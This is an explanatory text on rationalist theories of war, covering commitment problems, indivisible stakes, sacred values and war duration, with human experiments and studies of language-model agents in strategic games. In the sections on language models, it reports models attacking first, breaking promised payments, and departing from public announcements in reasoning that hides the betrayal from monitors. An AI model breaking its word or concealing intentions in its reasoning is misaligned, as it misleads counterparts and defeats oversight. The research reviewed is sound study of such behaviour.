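It is hard to show from the historical record that a state attacked because it could not trust a rival's promises. Its leaders usually also had private information, which could explain the attack instead, and nobody can rerun the crisis with an enforceable treaty. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell both sides the odds of winning and the costs of fighting, and vary whether a deal will hold. The experiments with people described here test Fearon's commitment problem directly, while those with language models mostly test the broader question of whether agents cooperate when each could gain by defecting.

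### When a longer future makes things worse

In Fearon's preventive-war model, repeated dealings make cooperation harder, although they often help people cooperate in other settings because each side can punish the other later. The longer the two sides will go on bargaining, the more the declining side loses by waiting until it is weak. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested this prediction with students playing for money.

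Player A offered player B a share of a resource worth 1. If B rejected the offer, each paid 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from then on. After each period, a computer randomly determined whether the game would continue, with a 0.3 chance of continuing in one treatment and 0.7 in the other. Everyone knew all these numbers.

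When the chance of continuing is 0.7, fighting in the first period is worth about 2.13 to B. Accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if A gives up the whole resource in the first period, because A will keep 0.76 of it in every later period, so B should reject every offer. When the chance is 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.8, and B should accept any first offer of about 0.73 or more.

Tingley ran each treatment with 36 students, in sessions of 12. Each student played everyone else in the session once, then played them all again. The table shows how often B rejected A's first offer.

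| First-period offers | Cycle | 0.3 chance of continuing | 0.7 chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | First | 55% | 54% |
| All | Second | 51% | 63% |
| 0.7 or more | First | 24% | 43% |
| 0.7 or more | Second | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, the longer future made no difference at first, and the gap in the second cycle was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The gap was much clearer among generous offers, which are the better comparison because many rejections in the short game were reasonable responses to low offers. Even in the second cycle of that game, A offered an average of only 0.63, less than B could expect from fighting.

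The model predicted no rejections in one treatment and only rejections in the other, and the students were still far from that. With the longer future, B accepted 39 percent of the generous offers in the second cycle, even though fighting would have earned B more on average. Making the game longer also meant that the players' combined cost of fighting, 0.4, fell from 28 percent of the game's expected value to 12 percent. Fearon's model includes both effects, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

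### Switching enforcement on and off

In both of Tingley's treatments, power shifted and A could not bind itself, so the treatments varied how severe the commitment problem was. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) describes an experiment with a control group that had no commitment problem.

Two players divide a prize of 10. A makes a demand, and B agrees or fights. A fight at this stage leaves each player with 3. If B agrees, the game moves to a second stage, where a fight would leave A with 5 and B with only 1. Without enforcement, A can change its demand at the second stage. It would ask for 9, and B would have to accept 1, so B should fight at the first stage and take 3. With enforcement, the program carries A's original demand over to the second stage. A should therefore ask for 7 at the first stage, which leaves B with 3, the same as B would get by fighting then.

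In both conditions, an even split would leave both players better off than an immediate fight. The shift in power is also the same, so the conditions differ only in whether A can go back on its word. Quek used fixed payoffs for fighting instead of a lottery, so a player's attitude to risk could not affect the choice.

Seventy Harvard students played five rounds with enforcement and five without, against changing opponents. Half started with enforcement and half without. They then played five more rounds in a version that allowed simultaneous moves. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) reports that the commitment problem sharply increased fighting, and that the effect persisted over repeated rounds and in the version with simultaneous moves. This is the most direct evidence that people will fight rather than take a deal they would otherwise accept, simply because the other side can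 break it.

Half of the students also did not know their opponent's cost of fighting, and this made no significant difference. But the result is weak evidence against private information, Fearon's other main mechanism. Without enforcement, B should fight whether or not it knows A's cost. With enforcement, fully rational players would not have fought even with private information. The instructions said that the opponent's cost could be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, but Quek gave everyone a cost of 2. A player in A's position who believed the instructions would do best by demanding 6 or 7, either of which is worth 5.4 on average, and an opponent with a cost of 2 would do at least as well by accepting either demand as by fighting.

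Quek also examined records of Japanese policy meetings in 1941. After the United States imposed a total oil embargo, which would sharply reduce Japan's future strength, Japanese leaders moved quickly toward war. This fits the commitment mechanism, though the embargo also gave Japan a more immediate reason to seize oil.

### Promises between people

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested several solutions to the commitment problem. In its game, a rising player and a declining player divide a pie worth 1 in each of two stages. The rising player makes both offers, and only the declining player can start a war, so it can't be fighting out of fear of being attacked. If it fights at either stage, each side pays C and the winner takes both pies, including anything the players had already divided.

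A rising player that gives away the whole first pie will offer nothing from the second, and the declining player will be too weak by then to do better by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining player. If its chance of winning at the first stage is P, it should fight immediately when

2P − C > 1

If the cost of war is 0.3, for example, the declining player should fight when its chance of winning is 80 percent, since war is then worth 1.3 to it. At 60 percent, war is worth only 0.9, and the rising player can offer it enough to prevent a war.

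Players fought less when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could bind itself to its second offer. Both results support Fearon's account, but the differences were small compared with the theory's prediction that either all pairs or none would fight, depending on the condition. Some pairs fought when the theory predicts a settlement, so something besides the commitment problem must also have led people to reject offers.

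Free-form messages before each game also reduced fighting, although the rising player could still break any promise it made. People evidently give such promises some weight, though they have none in the model. In another treatment, the same two people played the whole game repeatedly in fixed roles, which also led to fewer wars. This is compatible with Tingley's finding about longer futures, because in Tingley's game a long future meant a long period of weakness for B, with no return to its earlier strength. Here, each new game restored the declining player's advantage, so it could punish a rising player that had exploited it in the last one.

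When Abbink and colleagues made fighting very costly, preventive wars almost disappeared, as long as the rising player offered as much as it could at the first stage. Low costs made wars more common.

### Language models and the temptation to strike first

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language models play a game that resembles the standoff between Fearon's two gunslingers. In each period, two agents chose simultaneously between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. From best to worst, the outcomes for each agent were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Played once, this is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each agent does better by attacking no matter what the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack.

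In the baseline, the agents did not know how many periods there would be. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them post non-binding public messages. Four models each played 20 games in each condition, or 320 games in total. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack, except in the last row, which gives the share of individual agents that attacked.

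| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All games | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |
| Agents that attacked | 49.4% | 62.1% | 82.5% | 25.6% |

Adding a third agent would make an attack more likely even if each agent behaved as before, because more agents might attack. But individual agents also attacked more often, as the last row shows.

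The known end had the largest effect, and game theory explains why. An agent has no reason to hold back in the last period, since there are no later periods to protect. If both agents expect an attack in the last period, they have no reason to hold back in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Three-quarters of these games ended in the first period, and the models often gave this argument in their written explanations. But the explanations may be after-the-fact justifications, because the output format put the action before the reasoning.

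The reason messages helped is less obvious. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, an agent that believes a promise of restraint still does better by attacking. But an attack in Chupilkin's game also ends a peace that might have lasted. Suppose an agent gets 4 points for a surprise attack, 3 for each period in which both hold back, 2 if both attack, and 1 if it holds back and is attacked. If there is a 50 percent chance of another period after each one, lasting restraint is worth an average of 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 points, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. Each agent then does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and by attacking if it expects an attack. Messages can help two such agents settle on restraint, although an agent that planned to attack would also gain by promising peace.

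The timing of the attacks makes this explanation doubtful. Nearly all the attacks came in the first period, before either agent could read the other's messages, yet attacks in that period still fell from 51 to 33 out of 80 games. The agents may have expected messages to be useful later, or the mention of a public channel may have suggested that they were supposed to cooperate. Writing a peaceful message may also have made a model more likely to choose a peaceful action. An experiment that announced the channel but never delivered the messages could help separate these possibilities.

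Messages also did not protect the agents that held back. With messages, the number of games in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, but the number in which only one attacked rose from 25 to 27.

Chupilkin's game includes the temptation to strike first, which is one part of Fearon's argument. But the agents have nothing to divide, so they can't look for terms that would make an attack unattractive, and neither expects to become weaker. The results show that models respond to the temptation and to the length of the game, but not that they would fight a preventive war.

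### Enforced contracts between language models

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Quek's comparison. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two agents cross a four-by-four board of colored squares. Moving onto a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color, and each agent starts with chips of only one of the two colors. An agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left. It can promise to spend chips on some of its partner's later moves and then refuse to do so.

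This creates a hold-up problem. An agent that has already received help gains by keeping its own chips, so its partner has reason not to help first. Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. They failed to make 32 percent of the payments they had promised. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures were involuntary because the agent had run out of chips.

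In another version, the agents first negotiated which squares each would pay for. A separate model turned their agreement into a structured contract, and the program made the payments automatically. The agents' combined score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where neither could finish alone, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without contracts.

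Enforcement may not explain all of this improvement, because the contracts also gave the agents an extra round of planning. When a judge model enforced the agreement from the text of the negotiation instead, both agents finished only 46 percent of the time on the same boards, less often than with no contract. These agents tended to assume that the contract covered everything they needed and turned down further trades. Without contracts, broken promises don't explain all the losses. GPT-4.1 broke fewer promises than LLaMA Scout (23 percent compared with 53 percent) but had a lower combined score. Many of the failures probably came from poor planning, and more recent models may plan better.

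On boards where one agent could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger agent's. Unlike Fearon's rising state, the stronger agent therefore had little to gain from being able to bind itself.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared enforced contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six models played a prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which each player gains by defecting. In the table, 0 percent means the average payoff when everyone defects, and 100 percent means the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common over time.

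| Arrangement | All models equally common | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no help | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with their own and earlier partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
| New partners, with their own records only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can play for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contracts for payments between players | 80% | 100% |

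A contract can remove the temptation to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma from the experiment, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Now suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The models had to propose contracts themselves and vote on them, and one good proposal was often enough.

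Contracts benefited some models more than others. A version of Gemini 3 Flash that did not reason before answering averaged 114 percent, more than universal cooperation would have given it, while GPT-4o averaged 45 percent.

CoopEval is good evidence that models cooperate more when they can make binding agreements. Its result for repeated games is harder to apply to preventive war. Repetition helps in these games because a betrayed player can retaliate just as effectively in the next round. In Tingley's game, B's ability to retaliate shrinks after the first period, and a longer future gives B more reason to fight. A developer who relied on repeated dealings to prevent conflict between AI agents could therefore make it more likely if one agent were about to become much stronger.

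### Broken announcements

An agent that cannot enforce a deal has to judge whether the other will keep its word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games for groups of three to five players. The prompt included what the model and the other players had publicly announced, and the model then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their own announcements in 56.6 percent of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

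These figures overstate how readily the models would betray a partner. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models never chose to make a promise. Some of the broken promises also helped everyone. In one game, every player loses 5 unless somebody volunteers, and a volunteer gets 0. If all the players have announced that they won't volunteer, a model that volunteers anyway spares the whole group the loss, but it still counts as breaking its promise. Models broke their promises 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

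The lower figure is more relevant to commitment problems, and it is still high enough that relying on an unenforced promise would be risky. Most of the models' explanations did not acknowledge the broken promise, so monitoring their written reasoning for signs of betrayal would miss many cases. But the models were instructed to maximize their own payout and given no reason to value keeping their word. The other players' announcements were also written into the prompt, so no other agent had to decide whether to trust the model or fight while it still could.

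## Indivisible stakes and sacred values

If two princes claim one throne, every obvious settlement gives one of them everything. This is the problem of *indivisibility*, Fearon's third explanation of war. He mentions abortion in domestic politics and the choice of a king of Spain as possible examples, though neither fully convinces him.

Suppose A and B dispute an indivisible prize worth 1. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, but the only possible settlements are x = 0 and x = 1. Either one leaves one side with nothing, and that side does better by fighting. Indivisibility can cause a fight only if each side's chance of winning is larger than its cost of fighting. If A's chance were 95 percent, B's 5 percent chance would be worth less than its cost of 0.1, and B would let A have the prize.

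### Why few stakes are indivisible

Fearon gives three reasons to doubt that indivisible stakes explain many wars. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that gives way on one can gain on another. States can also pay each other. In the example, if A took the prize and paid B between 0.4 and 0.6, both would do better than by fighting. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Finally, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

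States often find such arrangements impossible in practice. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have alternated, but Fearon assumes nobody proposed this, because alternating kings would have violated too many conventions to be workable at home. Princes once freely bought, sold and partitioned land, but the rise of nationalism made such trades politically difficult for later leaders. Fearon concludes that domestic politics, more than the nature of the stake, usually prevents a compromise.

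### The loser of the coin toss

Powell treats a lottery over an indivisible prize as a commitment problem. In the example, a coin toss for the prize is worth 0.5 to each side and a fight is worth 0.4, so both prefer the toss. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and can still expect 0.4 from fighting, so the toss doesn't prevent a fight unless something stops the loser from starting one.

Fearon's other remedies have the same weakness. B could take A's payment and then fight for the prize anyway, and a king whose turn was over could refuse to leave the throne.

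The loser would accept the result of the toss if it expected to do worse by fighting. A deposit of more than 0.4, which the loser would forfeit by fighting, would be enough. The winner's possession of the prize might also be enough. If holding the prize raised the winner's chance in a later fight above 90 percent, the loser's expected gain from fighting would be less than the 0.1 cost of fighting.

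The odds of the lottery also have to reflect the parties' strength. If A would win a fight 80 percent of the time, fighting is worth 0.7 to A, so it would refuse a fair coin toss. Both sides would prefer a lottery that gave A an 80 percent chance to fighting.

### Experiments with payments and coin tosses

Erik Kimbrough, Roman Sheremeta and their coauthors have tested these remedies in experiments with people playing for money. Players who did not settle entered a contest for the prize, in which they spent money they could not recover. The more a player spent relative to the opponent, the better that player's chance of winning. Players who settled kept the money they would have spent on the contest.

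Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, let one player offer the other a payment to give up a prize of 60. In theory, each player should spend 15 in a contest and expect to earn 15. Accepting a binding payment ended the dispute, but the recipient of a non-binding payment could keep the money and still fight, so in theory nobody should have offered one. The experiment had 104 participants, who changed partners every round.

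| | No payments | Binding payments | Non-binding payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes settled without a fight | none possible | 68% | 14% |
| Average offer | none possible | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Average spending per player in a fight | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
| Average joint earnings, out of 60 | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |

The gap between 68 and 14 percent supports Powell's argument, because the prize and the possible payments were the same in both conditions. But recipients rejected 32.5 percent of the binding offers. The rejected offers averaged 23.3, while players in that condition earned an average of 3.5 from fighting. Neither indivisibility nor a commitment problem can explain these fights. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning or turn down offers they consider unfair.

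Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, replaced the payment with a fair coin toss that was binding if both players agreed to it. The prize was 100, and each unit the stronger player spent counted for more than a unit its opponent spent. When it counted 1.5 times as much, the stronger player could expect 36 from a fight and should have preferred the toss, worth 50. When it counted four times as much, the stronger player could expect 64 and should have fought. Pairs fought 40 percent of the time in the first case and 63 percent in the second. Fights were more common in the second case, as the theory predicted, but it also predicted that pairs would never fight in the first case and always fight in the second.

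Powell's problem arises when the loser can reject the result of the coin toss. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) put 198 people into fixed pairs for 30 rounds, again with a prize of 100. After each toss, either player could reject the result and start a contest that was, in theory, worth 25 to each player. A loser who cared only about that round's earnings should always have rejected the result. The table covers rounds 5 to 29.

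| Type of coin toss | Rounds with a toss | Losers who accepted the result | Rounds without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic and free | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Optional and free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Optional, at a cost of 5 to each player | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Most losers accepted the result of the coin flip even though nothing forced them to. Repetition probably helped, because partners who kept honoring the flips could each expect to win about half of the prizes. Rivals for a single throne have no later rounds to even things out.

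Losers were more likely to accept the result when both players had paid for the toss. The researchers think paying signaled a willingness to cooperate, much like the costly signals of resolve discussed earlier. But few pairs paid, so the fee led to more fights overall. Five of the pairs that never paid for a toss entered a contest every round but spent less than 10 between them on average, which turned the contest itself into an inexpensive lottery.

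### Stakes that people refuse to price

People sometimes refuse to trade a holy site or an ancestral homeland for anything. Valuing a stake very highly does not by itself rule out a settlement. It narrows the bargaining range relative to the prize, as in the earlier $1,000 example, but at even odds a fair coin toss is still better than a fight. A party rules out every settlement only if it objects to the trade or the lottery itself.

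In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied objections of this kind. They define a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as so important that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them (definition quoted in the blog post *Tetlock the Prophet*). A *taboo trade-off* breaks this rule, for example by putting a price on a sacred value. In two experiments, people responded to such trade-offs with moral outrage and "cleansing" (efforts to restore their own sense of moral purity).

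Fearon's argument about side payments assumes that a large enough payment makes up for any concession. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this assumption in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* by surveying 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about, but some also said that no benefit to their people could justify them. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees.

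The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one set, the first version students could read was a two-state solution in which Palestinians gave up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second added an Israeli payment of $1,000 a year to every Palestinian family for ten years. The third instead added a formal declaration that Israel gave up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

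When the deal included an added benefit, participants who were not absolutists showed less anger and less support for violence, as the bargaining model predicts, while absolutists showed more of both. In some versions the benefit was a life free of war or terrorism rather than money, so the backlash was not only a reaction to cash.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds that students would express intense anger and disgust fell by 48 percent, as did the odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by 75 percent.

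These concessions changed little in practice. In one deal offered to settlers, for example, Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, but Israel would already have taken in no refugees under the basic version. The concessions also didn't make participants noticeably more confident that the deal would be carried out, so they did not work by solving a commitment problem.

The results weaken Fearon's point about side payments but fit his point that disputes have many dimensions. An apology or recognition of the other side's rights can be part of a settlement even when money cannot. However, the participants were reacting to hypothetical deals, and none had to choose between accepting one and continuing the conflict.

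### Conviction or bargaining pose

A party that could easily compromise may call its stake sacred to get a better deal, since the claim is cheap talk. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with American students, found that people gave up supposedly absolute commitments fairly easily, which led some researchers to call such values "pseudosacred." Some policymakers argue that everyone must make trade-offs because nobody can devote unlimited time, money and effort to any single value.

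*Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) accepts that politicians sometimes exploit sacred values for their own gain, but argues that many of these commitments are sincere. A negotiator who was only pretending to hold a sacred value should welcome a larger offer. In 2005, researchers asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million less acceptable still. Follow-up interviews suggested that a small sum seemed like help for a family that had lost a wage earner or a home, while a large one made it look as though the bomber had acted for money.

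Atran and Axelrod also cite the Lakota Sioux, who have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills despite their poverty. A skeptic could reply that the Sioux are holding out for something they value more, but Atran and Axelrod object that this explanation can be made to fit any refusal after the fact and predicts nothing.

Refusals that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of sacred values than survey answers. People can express outrage to an interviewer without giving anything up, and may do so because they think a loyal member of their group should. The Sioux have forgone real money. In 2006, an international boycott of Hamas left the Palestinian government unable to pay its workers, but Hamas still would not recognize Israel's right to exist. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, took this as a sign that the refusal was essential to Hamas's values.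 But Hamas's leaders might also have lost support at home if they had given in, so the refusal does not prove that they held the value themselves.

A leader who is privately willing to trade away a stake may be unable to do so because the public considers it sacred. This fits Fearon's view that domestic politics often makes a stake indivisible. Sincere values can also coexist with calculation. *What Sustains Wars* warns that trying to buy off devoted fighters could backfire, but accepts that cost-benefit reasoning may influence struggles for power and resources.

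### Refusals by AI agents

An AI agent may treat a stake as indivisible because the good comes in whole units. Suppose two agents negotiate for companies that each need all of the same computing cluster. One company could pay the other to give up the cluster, or they could use it in alternate weeks. Either deal works only if each side can count on the other to keep it.

Training can also give an agent a rule that it won't break for any payment, such as never handing over medical records. This works like a sacred value in a negotiation, and the parties have to look for a deal that leaves the records out. The developer may have intended the refusal, since a rule against helping to build weapons, for example, would be of little use if a rich buyer could pay the agent to break it.

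The agent may instead be following its principal's instructions, perhaps to sell a collection only as a whole. Offering the agent more money may then achieve nothing, but a call to the principal could settle the matter. The principal may also have given the instruction as a bargaining tactic, because an agent with no authority to compromise can hold out for better terms.

Experimenters could distinguish these causes by raising the payment and then removing the instruction. If the agent accepts the higher payment, the first offer was probably too low. If it agrees only after the instruction is removed, the instruction was the obstacle. If it still refuses after both changes, the refusal is more likely to come from training.

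An agent's own account of its limit is unreliable because the agent can lie, as the bread seller did in the earlier haggling experiment. Instructions do not always set firm limits either. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiment sometimes accepted contracts they had been told to refuse. Even an agent that refuses more often as the payment rises does not necessarily hold anything sacred. It may refuse an unusually large offer for medical records because the size of the offer suggests that the buyer plans to misuse them.

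## What the course and end of a fight reveal about its cause

An agent that refuses an offer may be strong, distrustful or bound by a rule, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. The parties' later behavior can narrow this down. If they are fighting because one of them lacks information, they should settle once the fighting has supplied it, whereas better information should not help if the cause is that they cannot rely on each other's promises.

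### How fighting changes beliefs

A weak army can claim to be strong, but it can't win battles by doing so. Suppose A would win 75 percent of battles against a weak B and 25 percent against a strong B, and initially thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong. Losing one battle should raise A's estimate of the probability that B is strong from 50 to 75 percent. A second loss should raise it to 90 percent and a third to 96 percent. Because battles are partly luck, A could still win the fourth, which should lower its estimate to 90 percent.

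*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models two sides that learn from offers as well as from battles. Battle results are noisy but hard to fake. A side can mislead its opponent more easily through offers and refusals, but these can be more informative, because rejecting a good offer means bearing the losses of another battle. Once both sides roughly agree on how likely each outcome is, they have little left to learn by fighting and can settle, even if neither is bound to win. A weak side can even gain from briefly fighting a war it would eventually lose, if its opponent overestimates its strength and offers generous terms to stop.

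In the original solution to this model, the offers distinguish strong sides from weak ones within three rounds. Slantchev (2006) later corrected an error in the proof. A weaker side that is patient enough may make the same unacceptable offers as a strong one while it waits for better terms, so distinguishing them may take longer.

Refusing an offer also shows resolve. In Nakao (2024), *Simultaneous Battles and Sequential Battles in Bargaining Models of War*, an attacker has to win at sea before it can fight on land. Suppose the sea and the land are worth 1 each and the odds in each battle are even. As in the take-it-or-leave-it example, each battle costs A 0.1 and costs B anything from 0 to 0.4. Every B with a cost above about 0.18 accepts A's best opening offer, and the other 44 percent fight. A refusal therefore tells A that B's cost is below about 0.18, so if A wins at sea, it demands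 only 0.54 of the land, compared with 0.65 in the earlier example. Of the Bs that fought and lost at sea, 78 percent accept.

The chance to learn does not make war less likely to start. If both battles took place at once, only 37.5 percent of Bs would fight. According to Nakao, A opens with a tougher offer because only the most resolved opponents would refuse a generous one, and they would be hard to settle with later.

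### How each kind of fight should end

A fight caused by private information should end in a deal once the parties have learned enough, unless one side wins first. Learning should not end a fight caused by a commitment problem. In the preventive-war example, B already knows both sides' costs and A's current and future strength, so no battle can correct its beliefs. B should keep fighting until it has destroyed A's ability to grow, one side has won, or an outsider can guarantee a settlement. It should also care more about disarming A than about getting a somewhat better share.

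In *Logics of War* (2013), Weisiger finds a similar contrast in two centuries of interstate wars and nine case studies. Leaders who expected an easy victory usually discovered their mistake quickly and with fairly low casualties, which made it easier to negotiate an end to the war. States fighting preventive wars kept ambitious aims even when the war was going badly, and sometimes demanded unconditional surrender.

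But a negotiated end does not prove that private information caused the war. Slantchev (2003) shows in *The Power to Hurt* that fully informed states can fight a costly war and then settle. Leventoğlu and Slantchev find in *The Armed Peace* that opportunities to settle arise throughout a war caused by shifting power, and that the destruction can eventually make peace credible. The preventive-war example has a simpler version of this effect. If fighting reduced the yearly stake from 1 to less than about 0.13 and changed nothing else, B would no longer find the prize worth the cost of war.

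### How private information can sustain a long war

Powell (2006) objects that informational explanations often account poorly for prolonged conflict, because parties who can talk while they fight should learn quickly. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, show that how quickly the parties learn depends on what they don't know. In their model, a government makes repeated offers to rebels who may be weak or strong, and fighting continues until the rebels accept or one side wins. The table gives results for some of their examples.

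| What the government doesn't know | Time between offers | Average length of a war | Longest possible war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rebels' costs | A month | 1.9 months | 3 months |
| The rebels' costs | A day | A few days | 3 days |
| Their costs, and whether their odds of victory are 49 or 51 percent | A month | 4.4 months | 9 months |
| Their costs, and whether their odds of victory are 49 or 51 percent | A day | 3.2 months | 6.6 months |
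| Their costs, and whether it can defeat them at all | A month | 15 months | 35 months |
| Their costs, and whether it can defeat them at all | A week | 12 months | 33 months |

When only costs are unknown, frequent offers end the war almost at once. The rebels know that the government will soon improve a rejected offer, so the government gains little by starting with a low one. Powell (2004) had reached a similar result in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, and also found that uncertainty about strength may make at least one battle necessary.

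Uncertainty about strength has a larger effect because the rebels' strength also determines what the government could win by fighting. Fearon and Jin compare the government to someone buying a used car. The government may have to offer strong rebels more than it would ever concede to weak ones, and will regret the deal if weak rebels accept. Once its offers reach the most it would concede to weak rebels, it keeps raising them only if weak rebels are very unlikely to accept. The chance of a negotiated end is therefore fairly high for the first few offers, very low for a long stretch, and high again when the government offers enough to satisfy strong rebels.

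These results assume that the government will honor any offer the rebels accept. If it can return to war instead, weak rebels have another reason to refuse, since accepting would reveal their weakness and invite harsher terms. In one version of the model, neither weak nor strong rebels make peace until the government offers terms that strong rebels would accept.

The case in the last two rows of the table shows how long this can take. The stake yields 1 a year. The government gets 0.3 a year while fighting and would get 0.5 under a deal with strong rebels, so it loses 0.2 with each extra year of war. Victory would bring it 0.5 a year more than the deal from then on, worth 10 in total at a discount rate of 5 percent, so it fights on as long as its chance of victory is above 2 percent a year. It starts out 75 percent sure that the rebels are weak, and weak rebels last an average of one year.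 It becomes sure enough that the rebels are strong to offer the deal only after five years without a victory.

For those five years, neither side makes a serious offer or changes its aims, and then they suddenly settle. Fearon and Jin note that observers might conclude the stake was indivisible. Observers could also mistake the war for a pure commitment problem. Inability to commit does prolong it, since if the government can bind itself to its offers, the longest possible war is just under three years. *Slow to Learn* finds that fighting also does not fully reveal which type of opponent a side faces when the uncertainty is about how much one side wants to conquer the other. So observers cannot identify a war's cause from its length.

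### Evidence from past wars

According to Fearon and Jin, the median war between states since the Second World War has lasted 3.4 months and the longest about ten years, while the median civil war has lasted eight years and the longest more than sixty. Because civil wars last so long and end in negotiated settlements much less often than wars between states, Fearon and Jin think commitment problems drive many of them.

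They argue that their model also fits the way demands change. If wars began because leaders were biased or confused, and fighting gradually corrected their beliefs, both sides should adjust their demands as the war went on. In practice, they tend to hold to extreme aims and then shift suddenly into serious talks. In a 2009 book, Reiter examined 22 decisions about ending or continuing six major wars and found that leaders often kept or even raised their demands after serious defeats. Some feared that the enemy would break a settlement, which suggests a commitment problem. Some feared that a concession would look weak, which suggests private information. Others hoped that their luck would turn, which suggests either overconfidence or a reasonable gamble. Unchanged demands are therefore compatible with several causes.

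*Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay 2008) analyzed 379 observations of battles in twentieth-century wars. The chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 to 40 days of battle, fell over most of the remaining range, and rose sharply in the longest wars. Ramsay suggests that states that were bluffing drop out early, leaving resolved states that fight until one side is exhausted. He argues that if the two sides mainly learned from battles who would win, the chance of peace should generally rise as they fight more.

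The data have serious gaps, since they mostly cover wars involving Western powers or Israel and leave out naval battles. The Russo-Japanese War, for example, appears to end at Mukden in March 1905, two months before the decisive battle at Tsushima. When Ramsay controlled for differences between wars and decades, the pattern was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.114). He also counted every kind of ending, so the results don't directly test Fearon and Jin's prediction about negotiated endings. The decline in the middle doesn't mean any particular war became harder to end, because the wars that were easiest to end had already left the sample.

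Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) uses estimates of when each country suffered its battle deaths, across all the interstate wars in a standard dataset. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, but short bursts of intense fighting did not make it more likely. Countries were also more likely to make concessions when their results had worsened. These findings fit gradual learning better than Ramsay's do, though the two studies measure fighting differently. New leaders with no political ties to whoever was in power at the start were also more likely to end a war, so some apparent learning may come from replacing a leader who refused to learn.

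*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that even when agents learn rationally, a few noisy signals about relative strength can raise the risk of war, although enough of them eventually lower it. The earlier example with two possible costs shows how. A's cost is 0.1, B's is 0.1 or 0.3, and A makes the risky demand only if it thinks the high cost is more than 50 percent likely. If A's initial estimate is 40 percent, it makes a safe demand and there is no war. Now suppose A gets a clue about B's cost that is right 75 percent of the time. A clue that the cost is high raises A's estimate to 67 percent, so A makes the risky demand, which leads to war a third of the time. Since A gets such a clue 45 percent of the time, the overall risk of war rises from zero to 15 percent.

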